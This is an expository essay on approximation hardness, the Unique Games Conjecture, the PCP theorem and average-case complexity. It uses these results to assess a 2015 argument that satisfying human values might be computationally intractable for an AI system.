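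The host might instead use one table and drop as few guests as possible so that no two who remain have quarrelled. This is the *vertex cover* problem. A simple method picks any quarrelling pair, drops both, and repeats until no quarrels are left. Every solution has to drop at least one guest from each pair the method picked, so the method drops at most twice as many as necessary. Nobody has found a quick method that guarantees a constant factor below 2.

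Two further problems mark the extremes. Arora and Joseph Mitchell designed methods that bring the traveller's tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest when the towns are on a flat map and distances are measured in straight lines. Håstad showed that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a constant ratio for finding the largest set of points with no conflicts between them. The table compares these guarantees with the limits proved without the Unique Games Conjecture, as reported by Khot and by Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*.

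| Problem | Best known guarantee | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour on a flat map | Any factor above 1 | The exact optimum |
| Max-3-SAT | 7/8 of the constraints | Anything above 7/8 |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the best | Above 16/17, about 0.941 |
| Vertex cover | Twice the minimum | Below √2, about 1.41 times |
| Largest conflict-free set | No constant fraction | Any constant fraction |

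Håstad's result in the last row also applies to the choice of norms, because the proof that this choice is NP-hard matches each conflict-free set of points with a compatible set of norms of the same size. He stated his theorem for the mirror-image problem of finding a set in which every two points are linked. For any small ε, there are networks of *n* points that have a solution of size *n*¹⁻ᵋ, but in which no quick method can be relied on to find one of size *n*ᵋ. With a million norms and an ε of 0.1, this would mean that a compatible set of about 250,000 norms exists, but no quick method can be relied on to find a compatible set of even four. These figures describe worst cases and only indicate the scale, because the theorem concerns what happens as the lists of norms grow without limit.

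### The PCP theorem

Most results of this kind rest on the *PCP theorem* of 1992. The initials stand for "probabilistically checkable proofs".

Suppose someone claims that a plan exists which would please every resident, and offers the plan as proof. A checker has to go through all the residents, because the plan might displease only one resident in a million. According to the PCP theorem, such proofs can be written in a somewhat longer form that a checker can test by reading only a few places, chosen at random. If the claim is true, some proof passes every time, and if it is false, every attempted proof fails at least 99% of the time. The number of places the checker reads doesn't depend on the length of the proof. The same holds for every problem in NP.

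We can restate this fact about proofs in terms of constraint satisfaction. Each symbol of the proof is a variable, and each possible spot check is a constraint on the few symbols it reads. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies all the constraints, and if it is false, no assignment satisfies more than 1% of them. A fast method for telling these two cases apart would therefore let us solve every problem in NP quickly.

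A gap of 100% against 1% has been a theorem since the 1990s. A later result by Ran Raz extends it to constraints that involve only two variables each, provided the variables have enough possible values. The Unique Games Conjecture is that a similar gap exists for a much more restrictive type of constraint.

### A unique game worked by hand

A constraint on two variables is *unique* if each option for either variable leaves exactly one acceptable option for the other. *On the power of unique 2-prover 1-round games* (Khot, 2002) introduced the unique games conjecture in terms of a game, hence the name. In the game, a referee questions two players separately and compares their answers. The version with coloured networks is equivalent.

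Take five colours arranged in a wheel and numbered 0 to 4, so that the colour after 4 is 0. Four points, A, B, C and D, need colours that satisfy five constraints:

- B = A + 1
- C = B + 2
- C = A + 3
- D = C + 4
- A = D + 3

If A has colour 0, then B must be 1 and C must be 3, which also satisfies the third constraint. D must be 3 + 4 = 7, which is 2 on the wheel. The last constraint then requires A to be 2 + 3 = 5, which is 0 on the wheel, so this colouring satisfies every constraint.

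In a unique game, the colour of one point determines the colour of every point connected to it. A solver can therefore colour one point, follow the constraints outwards, and start again with another colour if it meets a contradiction. Each connected part of the network needs at most as many attempts as there are colours, so a unique game is easy to solve when all its constraints can hold. Checking whether two tables were enough was easy for the same reason.

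If the last constraint is changed to A = D + 4, the five constraints cannot all hold. Going from A to C to D and back to A adds 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, but the total around a loop must be a multiple of five. The best colouring satisfies four constraints and violates one of the two that involve D. Dropping C = A + 3 instead doesn't help, because the longer loop through B also adds up to 11.

With four points, it is easy to see which constraint to break. In a large network, a solver that follows the constraints goes wrong as soon as it follows one that the best colouring would break, because the colours before and after that constraint cannot both match the best colouring. If the best colouring breaks 1% of the constraints, scattered at random, a chain of 300 constraints has only about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

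The Unique Games Conjecture (UGC) is that no clever method gets around this difficulty. For every ε above 0, however small, there is a number of colours *k* such that it is NP-hard to distinguish between

- unique games with *k* colours in which some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, and
- unique games with *k* colours in which no colouring satisfies more than a fraction ε.

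The sentence that caused the worry in the 2015 post is the case ε = 0.01, which requires many colours. With five colours, a random colouring satisfies a fifth of the constraints on average, so no network's best colouring satisfies as few as 1%. With 100 colours, a random colouring still satisfies 1% on average, and Khot notes that the number of colours, *k*, has to grow at least exponentially in 1/ε.

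Any method that colours these networks well can also tell the two kinds apart, so colouring them well is at least as hard. A method with an approximation ratio of one half would satisfy at least 49.5% of the constraints in any network of the first kind and at most 1% in any of the second, so its score would show which kind each network was. The same reasoning works for any constant ratio. If the UGC is true and P differs from NP, no quick method for unique games guarantees a fixed fraction of the best score that holds for every number of colours.

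### What the conjecture implies for other problems

Khot's conjecture became famous because researchers could translate unique games into many problems that the older techniques had not settled. Khot and Oded Regev showed in 2003 that if the UGC is true, the simple factor of 2 for vertex cover is the best possible. Two years later, Khot and three colleagues showed that the conjecture would also make 0.878 the exact limit for Max-Cut. According to the Simons Foundation, most researchers had thought this odd number was an accident of the geometry and expected someone to improve on it.

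In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended these results to every Max-CSP whose constraints come from a fixed list of types. If the UGC is true, a semidefinite program much like the one that places guests on a sphere achieves the best ratio for each of these problems, and doing better is NP-hard.

Raghavendra's theorem also gives, for every type of constraint, a method that achieves whatever any quick method can guarantee. That guarantee is never zero when constraints are small. If each constraint covers three yes-or-no variables and at least one combination satisfies it, a random assignment satisfies it with a probability of at least 1/8, so it is always possible to guarantee satisfying 1/8 of the constraints. The guaranteed fraction can shrink towards zero, as it does in unique games, only when variables have many options or constraints cover many variables.

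### Evidence for the conjecture, and its status in 2026

In 2011 experts were about evenly split on whether the UGC was true. Ryan O'Donnell told the Simons Foundation that half were trying to prove it and half were trying to disprove it, and that neither group was succeeding.

The main evidence against the unique games conjecture is an algorithm that Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found in 2010. It solves unique games in more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time. Most NP-hard problems have no known algorithm this fast, so the result suggested that unique games may be easier than the conjecture claims. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because a reduction from an NP-hard problem to unique games could make the instances much larger. If a reduction turned a Max-3-SAT problem of size *n* into a unique game of size *N* = *n*¹⁰, an algorithm that took 2 to the power *N*⁰·¹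 steps on the unique game would take 2ⁿ steps on the original problem, which is no faster than trying every assignment.

The suspicion depends on the exponential time hypothesis, the belief that the standard NP-hard problems take fully exponential time. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October 2026 that their AI models had disproved the hypothesis, and that researchers closely associated with it were helping to organise an independent review. If the disproof holds up, the fast algorithm for unique games will be weaker evidence against the UGC.

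The best evidence in favour was the *2-to-2 theorem*, which Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others completed in 2018. It concerns slightly looser constraints, in which each option for one variable leaves two acceptable options for the other. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances where almost all of these constraints can be satisfied together from instances where almost none can. Each looser constraint combines two unique ones. Keeping one of the two at random preserves about half of the constraints that a good assignment satisfies, and it can't make a bad instance any better. So it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games with a value of at least one half from those with a value of at most ε. Proving the UGC required raising that half to nearly 1.

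In October 2025, *The quantum smooth label cover problem is undecidable* described the conjecture as unresolved despite enormous effort. It also noted that the conjecture's quantum analogue, in which the two players in the game may share entangled particles, is false.

The situation changed within a month. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September 2026 Minzer began receiving messages about a rumoured proof by OpenAI, advising him to publish anything he had. Three days later Fei and colleagues posted a related theorem about games in which each option on one side leaves one acceptable option on the other, while each option on that other side leaves four on the first. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish games of this kind in which *all* the constraints can hold from those in which almost none can. It follows that even when a network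 can be properly coloured with three colours, finding a proper colouring with any larger fixed number, such as a thousand, is NP-hard.

OpenAI released its proof of the UGC itself on 6 October, as part of a large collection of mathematics written by AI. *Lean*, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, had accepted it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the collection, gives the theorem, which is the full conjecture, as a polynomial-time reduction from the yes-or-no version of Max-3-SAT to unique games with "shift by a fixed amount" constraints, like those on the colour wheel. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, satisfiable inputs become games with value at least 1 − ε, and unsatisfiable inputs become games with value at most δ.

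The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without an AI system's help. She also noticed that the collection claims to prove the main consequences for Max-Cut and for CSPs in general directly, without using the UGC.

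Even with a Lean certificate, someone may have translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly, in which case the program checked a proof of something else, as the complexity theorist Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. He expects people to read the proofs and repair them where necessary, which will take time. He nevertheless treats the conjecture as settled, and by mid-November he was making jokes that took the proof for granted, in *A More Impressive Use of AI than Proving the Unique Game Conjecture*. But *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), from late October, still states it as a conjecture. The UGC seems very likely to be true because a machine has checked the proof, though few people have worked through it.

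### The 99% and the 1% in the 2015 argument

The 2015 post's third premise, that the colouring problem is hard even to approximate, has much stronger support now than when the post was written. One commenter objected that there was no particularly compelling support for the UGC, but that objection is much less convincing today.

But the argument never needed the UGC. The PCP theorem already gives, without any conjecture, a constraint problem with no quick way to tell whether nearly all the constraints can be satisfied or almost none can. If the existence of such a problem were enough to threaten friendly AI, it would have done so since the 1990s. So whether the 2026 proof is correct matters little to the post's argument, which depends on whether the search for a good outcome involves constraints of the hard kind.

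In *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, the same commenter said that the UGC makes only "some classes" of constraint problem hard to approximate, and the author replied that it surely applied to all sorts of them. They were making different points, and both were partly right. Raghavendra's theorem covers every Max-CSP with a fixed list of constraint types, but it gives each its own limit. The limit is close to zero for unique games with enough colours, 0.878 for Max-Cut, and 7/8 for problems like satisfying three-wish residents. A commenter cited the Max-Cut figure in the discussion as an example of a problem with a good guarantee.

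In one respect, the colouring problem suits the post's argument better than it may appear. A unique game is easy when all its constraints can be satisfied together, so it can be hard only when some must fail. The post's first premise, that limited resources make perfect satisfaction impossible, would put human values in the second case. But scarcity doesn't show that the constraints are unique, or that an AI system would meet the networks on which every quick method fails.

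The fourth premise was that heuristics are limited, "as the UGC itself demonstrates". The UGC limits only the score that a fast method can guarantee for every instance. The Goemans–Williamson method often finds seatings that score much higher than 0.878 of the best, which is consistent with the conjecture.

### Counting constraints and measuring value

All of these ratios compare scores based on the number of satisfied constraints or their total weight. Whether 88% or 99% of the best score is good depends on what the score measures.

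The rescuer with two shelters wants to keep hostile evacuees apart. Suppose there are 1,000 hostile pairs and the best division separates 990 of them. Using a formula that Khot gives, the Goemans–Williamson method guarantees about 936 on average, which is almost 95% of the best. But the rescuer cares about fights, and there may now be 64 of them instead of 10. In general, if the best division leaves a fraction ε of the pairs together, the method may leave as many as

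arccos(1 − 2ε) / π

and, given the UGC, no quick method can guarantee noticeably fewer.

| Pairs left together by the best division | Pairs the method may leave together | Share of the best score, counting separated pairs | Fights, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 88% | 2 times as many |
| 1% | 6.4% | 95% | 6 times as many |
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 99.4% | 64 times as many |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the guarantee improves if the rescuer counts separated pairs and worsens if she counts fights, although the shelters and the people are the same. A complete value specification would determine how bad each number of fights is, but it would not put the guarantee in those terms.

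Suppose 100 candidate norms form 50 incompatible pairs. The simple vertex cover method drops both norms in every pair. This is within its guaranteed factor of 2, since at least 50 norms have to go, but it leaves no norms when 50 could have been kept. Any sensible authority would restore one norm from each pair, but the guarantee doesn't require it. This is how vertex cover can have a reasonable guarantee while the largest conflict-free set has none, even though the norms dropped in one problem are exactly those not kept in the other.

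Differences in importance are less of a problem. If a school matters five times as much as a fence, the council can list the demand for a school five times, and the theory still applies. Fei and colleagues allow repeated constraints in their definition for unique games and related problems. But an unweighted guarantee is not enough for weighted demands, because a plan could satisfy 99% of a thousand demands and fail on ten that matter more than the other 990 combined.

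Weighting causes problems when a demand seems absolute. Suppose avoiding torture weighs 99 times as much as everything else combined. Then every outcome without torture scores at least 99% of the best, so a 99% guarantee can be met without health, friendship or anything else on Frankena's list. The alternative is to treat the ban on torture as a strict rule and apply the guarantee to the remaining demands. This works well for prohibitions that an agent can always obey by not doing something. But when strict rules require things to happen, finding even one outcome that meets them all can be NP-hard, as it is in three-colouring.

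A ratio also needs a zero point, and human values may not have one. In the council's example with the stronger noise rules, the best plan scored 17. Filling all three sites with parks scores 12, or 71% of the best, without building the school or the workshop the town asked for. The plan with a school, a park and a workshop scores 16, or 94% of the best, but only 80% if the three-park plan is counted as zero. Adding 100 to every score would leave the ranking of plans unchanged but raise both the 71% and the 94% above 95%.

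The natural baseline for Max-3-SAT is random choice. A council that decided every issue by coin toss would please 7/8 of its residents on average, and Håstad's theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed improvement on that. For Max-Cut, coin tosses separate half of the pairs on average, and the Goemans–Williamson algorithm usually guarantees more.

Some sensible measures of value don't add up separate demands. *Nash social welfare* multiplies people's benefits together, so a division of goods that leaves one person with nothing scores zero, however well everyone else does. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (2026) uses the UGC to strengthen the known limits on approximating it. An AI system that judged outcomes by how well each person fared, rather than by counting constraints, could therefore face problems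 in which getting close is hard.

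## Worst-case and typical-case difficulty

Limits on approximation concern guarantees that must hold on every instance, so a few hard instances are enough to make a method fail. A commenter on *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* saw no reason to expect human values to be one of them, "since nobody is choosing human values adversarially with this problem in mind". The author agreed, but asked how likely human values were to be the best case. Another participant had the impression that average instances of many NP-hard problems are tractable, while a third thought that they are almost as hard as the hardest.

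### One world is a single instance

Everyone in this exchange treated human values as one instance of a problem, but complexity theory applies very little to single instances. Polynomial time and NP-hardness describe how the number of steps grows over an infinite family of instances. For any yes-or-no question about one world, such as whether some achievable outcome scores at least 90, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, and both finish immediately. The definitions don't require anyone to know which program is correct.

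For the claim of hardness to have content, something must grow while the values stay fixed. There are at least four candidates:

- The number of people. The rescuer's problem grows this way, because the rule that fewer fights are better stays the same while the list of evacuees gets longer. Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs.
- The resources. More land, energy and matter give an AI system more to arrange, though they may also make it easier to reconcile people's demands.
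- The time horizon. With ten options a day, there are 10⁷ plans for a week and 10³⁶⁵ for a year.
- The required precision. The world stays as it is, but the outcome has to come within 10% of the best, then 1%, then 0.1%.

The difficulty of an optimization problem can depend on how close to the best a solution must be. In the knapsack problem, a standard method finds a solution within any chosen percentage of the best. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of items and the inverse of the permitted shortfall. In Max-Cut, guaranteeing a solution above about 94% of the best is NP-hard.

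A world with a powerful AI system might well grow in several of these ways at once. Impagliazzo (1995) remarks in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that the inputs people care about get larger as technology improves, because most computational problems come from the technology itself.

Even so, a theorem about how a problem's difficulty grows doesn't establish the size at which the problem becomes infeasible. Playing draughts perfectly on an *n*-by-*n* board provably takes exponential time as *n* grows. Yet in 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that perfect play from the opening position on the ordinary eight-by-eight board, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, leads to a draw. Claims that a problem is infeasible at a particular size usually rest on experience. For example, much encryption depends on factoring large numbers being intractable,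 and Impagliazzo says people believe it is because decades of research have produced no good method.

### Averages need a distribution

For a fixed family of instances, typical-case difficulty depends on how often each instance occurs. A guest list on which nobody has quarrelled is a trivial instance of Max-Cut, and a host whose friends all get along will almost always face trivial instances like this.

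Levin (1986), in *Average Case Complete Problems*, made this precise by pairing a problem with a probability distribution over its instances. The same problem may be easy on average under one distribution and hard under another.

Average running time is an unreliable test of whether a problem is "easy on average" because it can depend too heavily on the machine. Suppose a method takes *n* steps on almost all instances of size *n*, but 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them. Its average is about *n* + 1 steps. On a machine that squares the number of steps for each instance, the rare instances take 4ⁿ steps each, and the average rises to about 2ⁿ. A change of machine should not turn an easy problem into a hard one, so Levin's definition averages a small power of the running time instead. A method with running time *T* is polynomial on average if, for some ε above 0, the average of *T* ᵋ stays below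 a constant multiple of *n*. With ε = ¼, the method meets this definition on both machines.

Impagliazzo gives an equivalent version that is easier to picture. The method takes an instance and a tolerance δ, and returns either a correct answer or a question mark. It can return a question mark on at most a fraction δ of instances, and its running time must be polynomial in the instance size and 1/δ. Instances that need a million times the usual effort can exist only if they are correspondingly rare.

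Levin also found a problem that is as hard on average as any in NP. A tile is a square with a letter at each corner, and two tiles may touch only where their letters match. Given a list of permitted tiles and a row of tiles laid at random, the task is to extend the row to a complete square. If some method does this quickly on average, then every problem in NP is easy on average under every distribution whose probabilities are simple to compute. The result plays the same part in average-case theory as the first NP-hard problems did in worst-case theory, but it doesn't establish that tiling is hard on average.

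### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows how worst-case and average-case hardness are related. Impagliazzo described five possibilities, which he called worlds, and illustrated them with Professor Grouse, a fictional version of the teacher who told the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Humiliated by Gauss's quick answer, Grouse looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose solution Grouse can show to the class.

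| World | What holds there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | Nothing, since Gauss can solve whatever Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding them is itself hard | Spend a week finding a problem that takes Gauss more than a day |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but not together with solutions | Stump Gauss, but also himself |
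| Minicrypt | People can produce hard instances whose solutions they know | Stump Gauss and then reveal the answer |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can also agree on a secret in public | Let the rest of the class in on the answer while Gauss listens |

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, because the public-key encryption in use appeared to be secure. The claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis would not by itself rule out any of his five worlds, since an algorithm can be much faster than exponential time and still not run in polynomial time.

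The commenter's point about adversaries describes Heuristica well, and Impagliazzo also makes it. He says that "real life" is presumably not so adversarial that it would solve intractable problems just to make our problems hard. For practical purposes, Heuristica would then be no different from Algorithmica.

He then gives a reason to doubt this. In Heuristica, the time it takes to solve a problem can depend on the time it took to come up with it. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as coming up with it, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem took time *T* to come up with, it takes 2*T* to solve. The second problem has then taken 3*T* to come up with, so it takes 6*T* to solve, which brings the total to 9*T*. The total triples with each problem and passes 59,000*T* after ten.

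Nobody designed human values to be hard to satisfy, but an AI system that acts over a long period would, after the first few years, be working in a world shaped by its own earlier plans. Those plans are the results of long searches, so the situations they lead to are not like ones that arise by chance. Impagliazzo gives the example of chip design, where a method that checks most circuits quickly may be of little use to an engineer who wants the smallest circuit for a job. The smallest circuits are unusual and may be the ones on which the method fails.

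In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, some instances are hard because someone made them hard. For example, a family may want to recover photographs from an encrypted archive after losing the password. Any proposed password is quick to check, but finding the right one may be beyond any AI system. Satisfying human values therefore sometimes requires solving a typical instance of a hard problem. But this is a small, isolated demand, and failing to meet it does not affect anything else the family values.

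### Random demands and the satisfiability threshold

Researchers have studied typical-case difficulty most closely in random 3-SAT. This is the town council's problem with three randomly chosen wishes per resident. The council must either find a plan that pleases everyone or show that none exists.

The number of residents per project determines almost everything. With *n* projects and *m* residents, there are 2ⁿ plans, and each plan pleases all the residents with probability (7/8)ᵐ. The average number of plans that please everyone is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. With 100 projects, this gives:

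| Residents per project | Average number of plans that please everyone |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 4.27 | 220,000 |
| 5.19 | About 1 |
| 6 | 0.00002 |

Plans that please everyone usually disappear at about 4.27 residents per project, earlier than the figure of about 5.19 that the average number of such plans would suggest. At 4.27, only around half of the towns have a plan that pleases everyone, but the average is still in the hundreds of thousands because a few towns have enormous numbers of them. The figure of 4.27 comes from experiments and from calculations in statistical physics.

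Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor suggested in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991) that the hard instances of many NP-hard problems cluster around sudden changes of this kind. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured the effect for random 3-SAT in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992). They ran a standard search procedure that fixes one variable at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. The procedure was quick when there were few constraints per variable, slowest at about 4.3 constraints per variable, and faster again above that.

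With few residents per project, so many plans work that the search soon finds one. With many, contradictions appear after only a few choices, so the search can rule out large groups of plans early. Near the threshold, the search can spend a long time extending a partial plan before finding that it fails. Cases above the threshold are easier only by comparison, because the time such procedures need still grows exponentially with the number of projects at any fixed ratio above the threshold.

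The search in the 2015 argument is therefore not necessarily hard just because values are "numerous" or "contradictory". If a town has far more demands than it can meet, the council can often discover quickly that they conflict, so the town is unlikely to be the worst instance of 3-SAT. The council would then want the best compromise, and finding it is a different problem. It is unknown where human values and available resources would put the world on this scale, which applies only to demands picked at random.

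### Near-best plans that lie far apart

Quick methods get stuck well short of the best solution on some random problems. Suppose the list of candidate norms grows from 100 to a million, and each pair is incompatible with probability one half. The largest compatible set then has about 33 norms. A simple method goes down the list and keeps each norm that is compatible with those already kept, and it ends up with about 20. In 1976 Richard Karp asked for a quick method that finds a set substantially larger than half the maximum size as the lists grow, and decades of work failed to produce one.

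Half of the maximum is much better than any quick method can guarantee in the worst case, because Håstad's theorem rules out guaranteeing any fixed fraction unless P equals NP.

David Gamarnik and others trace such barriers to the *overlap gap property*. A problem has this property if any two near-best solutions are either almost the same or very different, with nothing in between. To see why that would obstruct an algorithm, consider a method that is stable, meaning that a small change to the instance changes its answer only slightly. The argument runs as follows:

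1. Take one random town and replace its residents one at a time until the town is entirely new.
2. The near-best plans for the old town and the new one have little in common, so the method's answer must change a great deal along the way.
3. Because the method is stable, its answer changes in small steps, so at some point it is at a middling distance from where it began.
4. If the gap holds across the whole sequence of towns, no near-best plan lies at that distance. The method must therefore have failed on at least one town.

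Many practical methods are stable in this sense, including those that improve a plan by looking at a few nearby constraints at a time. In 2021, Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used a refined version of the argument to rule out a broad class of algorithms for random problems that are like 3-SAT but have more wishes per resident, at ratios where solutions still exist.

The argument doesn't cover methods that exploit special structure. If each resident instead wants an *odd* number of three chosen projects built, the problem can have the same gap between solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves it quickly because every demand is a linear equation. The gap is evidence of difficulty for certain kinds of method, and it comes from models with independent demands. Human values may also have near-best outcomes that differ enormously, such as a world of cities and a world of villages, but the argument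 applies only if there are no near-best outcomes in between.

### Adding noise to the worst case

Random instances may be too disorderly to represent real ones, and worst cases too contrived. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise in the early 2000s called *smoothed analysis*. An adversary picks the worst instance it can, and then chance alters every number in it slightly. The smoothed running time is

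max over instances *x* of the average of *T*(*x* + σ · noise)

where σ sets the size of the noise. A method does well if this quantity is polynomial in the size of the instance and in 1/σ.

The simplex method finds the best way to divide resources when all the benefits and limits are simple sums. It takes exponential time on certain specially built instances but has worked well in practice for decades. Spielman and Teng proved that, for at least one version of the method, the smoothed running time is polynomial, meaning the expected time after a little random noise is added to an instance's numbers. The bad instances depend on exact coincidences among their numbers, which the noise destroys.

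Smoothed analysis suits the commenter's objection because it allows for an unlucky situation but assumes that no one controls the exact numbers. It helps with only some of the problems in this debate. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that the knapsack problem becomes easy when random noise is added to its inputs, so choosing among norms that differ in value and in the resources they require should rarely be very hard.

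Max-Cut, by contrast, stays hard when the weights change slightly, because its difficulty comes from which people are hostile to each other. Suppose the rescuer has 1,000 hostile pairs, each with a weight of 1, and noise changes every weight by less than 1/2,000. The total for any division then changes by less than ½. A division that separates even one more pair than another still has the higher total, so the best division under the noisy weights is also a best division under the original ones. A quick method for the noisy problem would therefore solve the original exactly.

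### Whether hard approximation implies hard averages

The UGC implies that many problems are hard to approximate. One participant in the 2015 discussion argued that the UGC and more widely accepted conjectures together suggest that the average instance is almost as hard as the hardest. When asked for details, the participant replied that formalising the claim was difficult and still an open problem, and that the main reasons for believing it were empirical.

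Random 3-SAT is a counterexample to the general inference from worst-case to typical-case difficulty. Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best score for Max-3-SAT is NP-hard. But in a large random town with 1,000 residents per project, almost certainly no plan pleases more than 89.4% of the residents, because the chance that a given plan does so is tiny even when multiplied by the number of plans. Deciding each project by coin toss pleases 87.5% on average, which is about 98% of the best, so these instances are very easy to approximate.

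Unique games give little support to the inference either. Researchers spent years constructing instances to defeat the known algorithms, but according to *Truth vs Proof* (2012), an article on the blog Windows on Theory, a stronger family of semidefinite programs can solve those instances in polynomial time. However, OpenAI's proof of the UGC translates 3-SAT instances into unique games, so any distribution of 3-SAT instances that is hard on average would produce a distribution of unique games that is also hard on average. This still requires a hard distribution of 3-SAT instances, and nothing suggests that the translated games resemble situations people care about.

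The participant's inference is a theorem in one area, the study of lattices. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a standard problem is to find a full set of short, independent steps between its points. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for SIS over integers* (2026) links this problem to a puzzle in which one is given a random table of integers and must find small integer multiples of its columns that add up to zero. Anyone who could solve random puzzles of this kind in polynomial time, with more than a negligible chance of success, could approximate the lattice problem on *every* lattice to within a factor of about *n*^1.5. So if that approximation is hard in the worst case, the random puzzles are hard too.

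In 100 dimensions, the factor is about 1,000, ignoring smaller terms. Theorists don't expect such a loose approximation to be NP-hard, so the theorem doesn't connect the average case to the problems in the 2015 argument. The theorem also depends on the geometry of lattices, and nobody has found anything similar for satisfying demands in general.

### Most instances easy, many instances hard

The same participant made a more careful claim, that padding can produce NP-hard problems in which most random instances are easy, but the number of hard instances must still grow faster than any polynomial.

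A problem can be NP-hard even if almost all of its instances are easy. For example, any NP-hard yes-or-no problem can be modified so that the answer is automatically "no" unless the first half of an instance's symbols are zeros, in which case the second half is a puzzle from the original problem. With 100 binary symbols, at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ instances contain a puzzle, or about one in 10¹⁵, so a method that always answers "no" is almost never wrong on random instances. The modified problem is still NP-hard, because any original puzzle can be turned into an instance of it by putting an equal number of zeros in front.

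For the second half, suppose a quick method failed on only polynomially many instances of each size. We could store the correct answers to those instances in a table and look them up. Every problem in NP could then be solved quickly with a modest table for each size, which most theorists consider very unlikely. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) describes several similar results that limit how rarely heuristics can fail on NP-hard problems.

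These limits apply to the number of failures, which can be large even when the proportion is tiny. Among instances of 1,000 binary symbols, 10³⁰ hard ones would be far more than anyone could list, but fewer than one in 10²⁷⁰ of the total. *The Opacity of Backbones* (2016) notes that a problem being hard "doesn't mean it is hard often." So the padding argument doesn't support the fear that a typical instance is hard.

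### Recent links between the two kinds of difficulty

For some problems, a method that works on typical instances can be converted into one that works on all of them. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) includes a particularly clear case. The task is to multiply a matrix *A*, a square table of numbers, by a list of numbers *v*, in arithmetic that wraps round like the colour wheel. Choose a completely random matrix *X* and use the identity

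*Av* = (*A* + *X*)*v* − *Xv*

For any *A*, *A* + *X* is as random as *X*. Solving an awkward instance *A* therefore reduces to solving two typical ones, *A* + *X* and *X*, and subtracting the second answer from the first. The theorem converts a method that succeeds with probability α into one that is reliable on every input and takes roughly 1/α times as long, with a further factor that depends on the error allowed.

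Repeating an unreliable method is not enough by itself, because all its failures may be on the inputs someone needs. *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2025) makes this point, then describes a way around the problem.

The same trick would settle the dispute between the commenters if it worked for constraint problems. If an unusual set of demands could be disguised as two random sets, typical instances would be as hard as the worst. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists several problems for which such reductions exist, including certain lattice problems and the discrete logarithms used in cryptography. It adds that "black-box" reductions, which use the average-case method only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, are unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in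 NP.

*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons. If an NP-complete problem had a reduction of this kind that fixed all its questions in advance, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse. The hierarchy extends NP to questions with a fixed number of alternations, such as "is there a plan that works whatever the opponent does?" Most theorists believe that each extra alternation makes some problems harder.

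There is a weaker link between worst-case and typical-case difficulty. If NP has no fast randomised algorithms in the worst case, then for every fast algorithm there is an efficient way to generate instances on which it often errs. The generator may depend on the algorithm, so this doesn't give a single distribution that is hard for all fast algorithms. But it implies that someone who knew an AI system's fixed methods could in principle produce situations that the system often handles badly.

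Goldberg and colleagues also describe the best positive result so far, which Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021. If every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, all of them can be solved in the worst case in about 2 to the power *n*/log *n* steps, slightly better than exhaustive search. As of October 2026, no one knew whether they could then be solved in polynomial time. Goldberg and colleagues showed that this question is equivalent to one about estimating how far strings can be compressed, and that a large class of standard proof techniques cannot answer it. So even if someone proved that P differs from NP, we would not know that this makes typical instances hard.

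### A distribution for human values

Theory alone can't settle the dispute in the thread, because neither side specified a distribution of cases. "Typical" might mean typical among randomly generated demands, among the values that evolved species could have, or among the situations an AI system will face. The first is the easiest to study but the least plausible, because human demands are far from independent. Most people want food, safety and company for related reasons.

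Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, studied a distribution for cases where all we know about the instances is that some computable process produced them. It gives each instance *x* a probability of about 2 to the power −*K*(*x*), where *K*(*x*) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so instances with short descriptions are likely. Under this distribution, every algorithm's average running time is within a constant factor of its worst-case running time, so an NP-hard problem is hard on average unless P equals NP.

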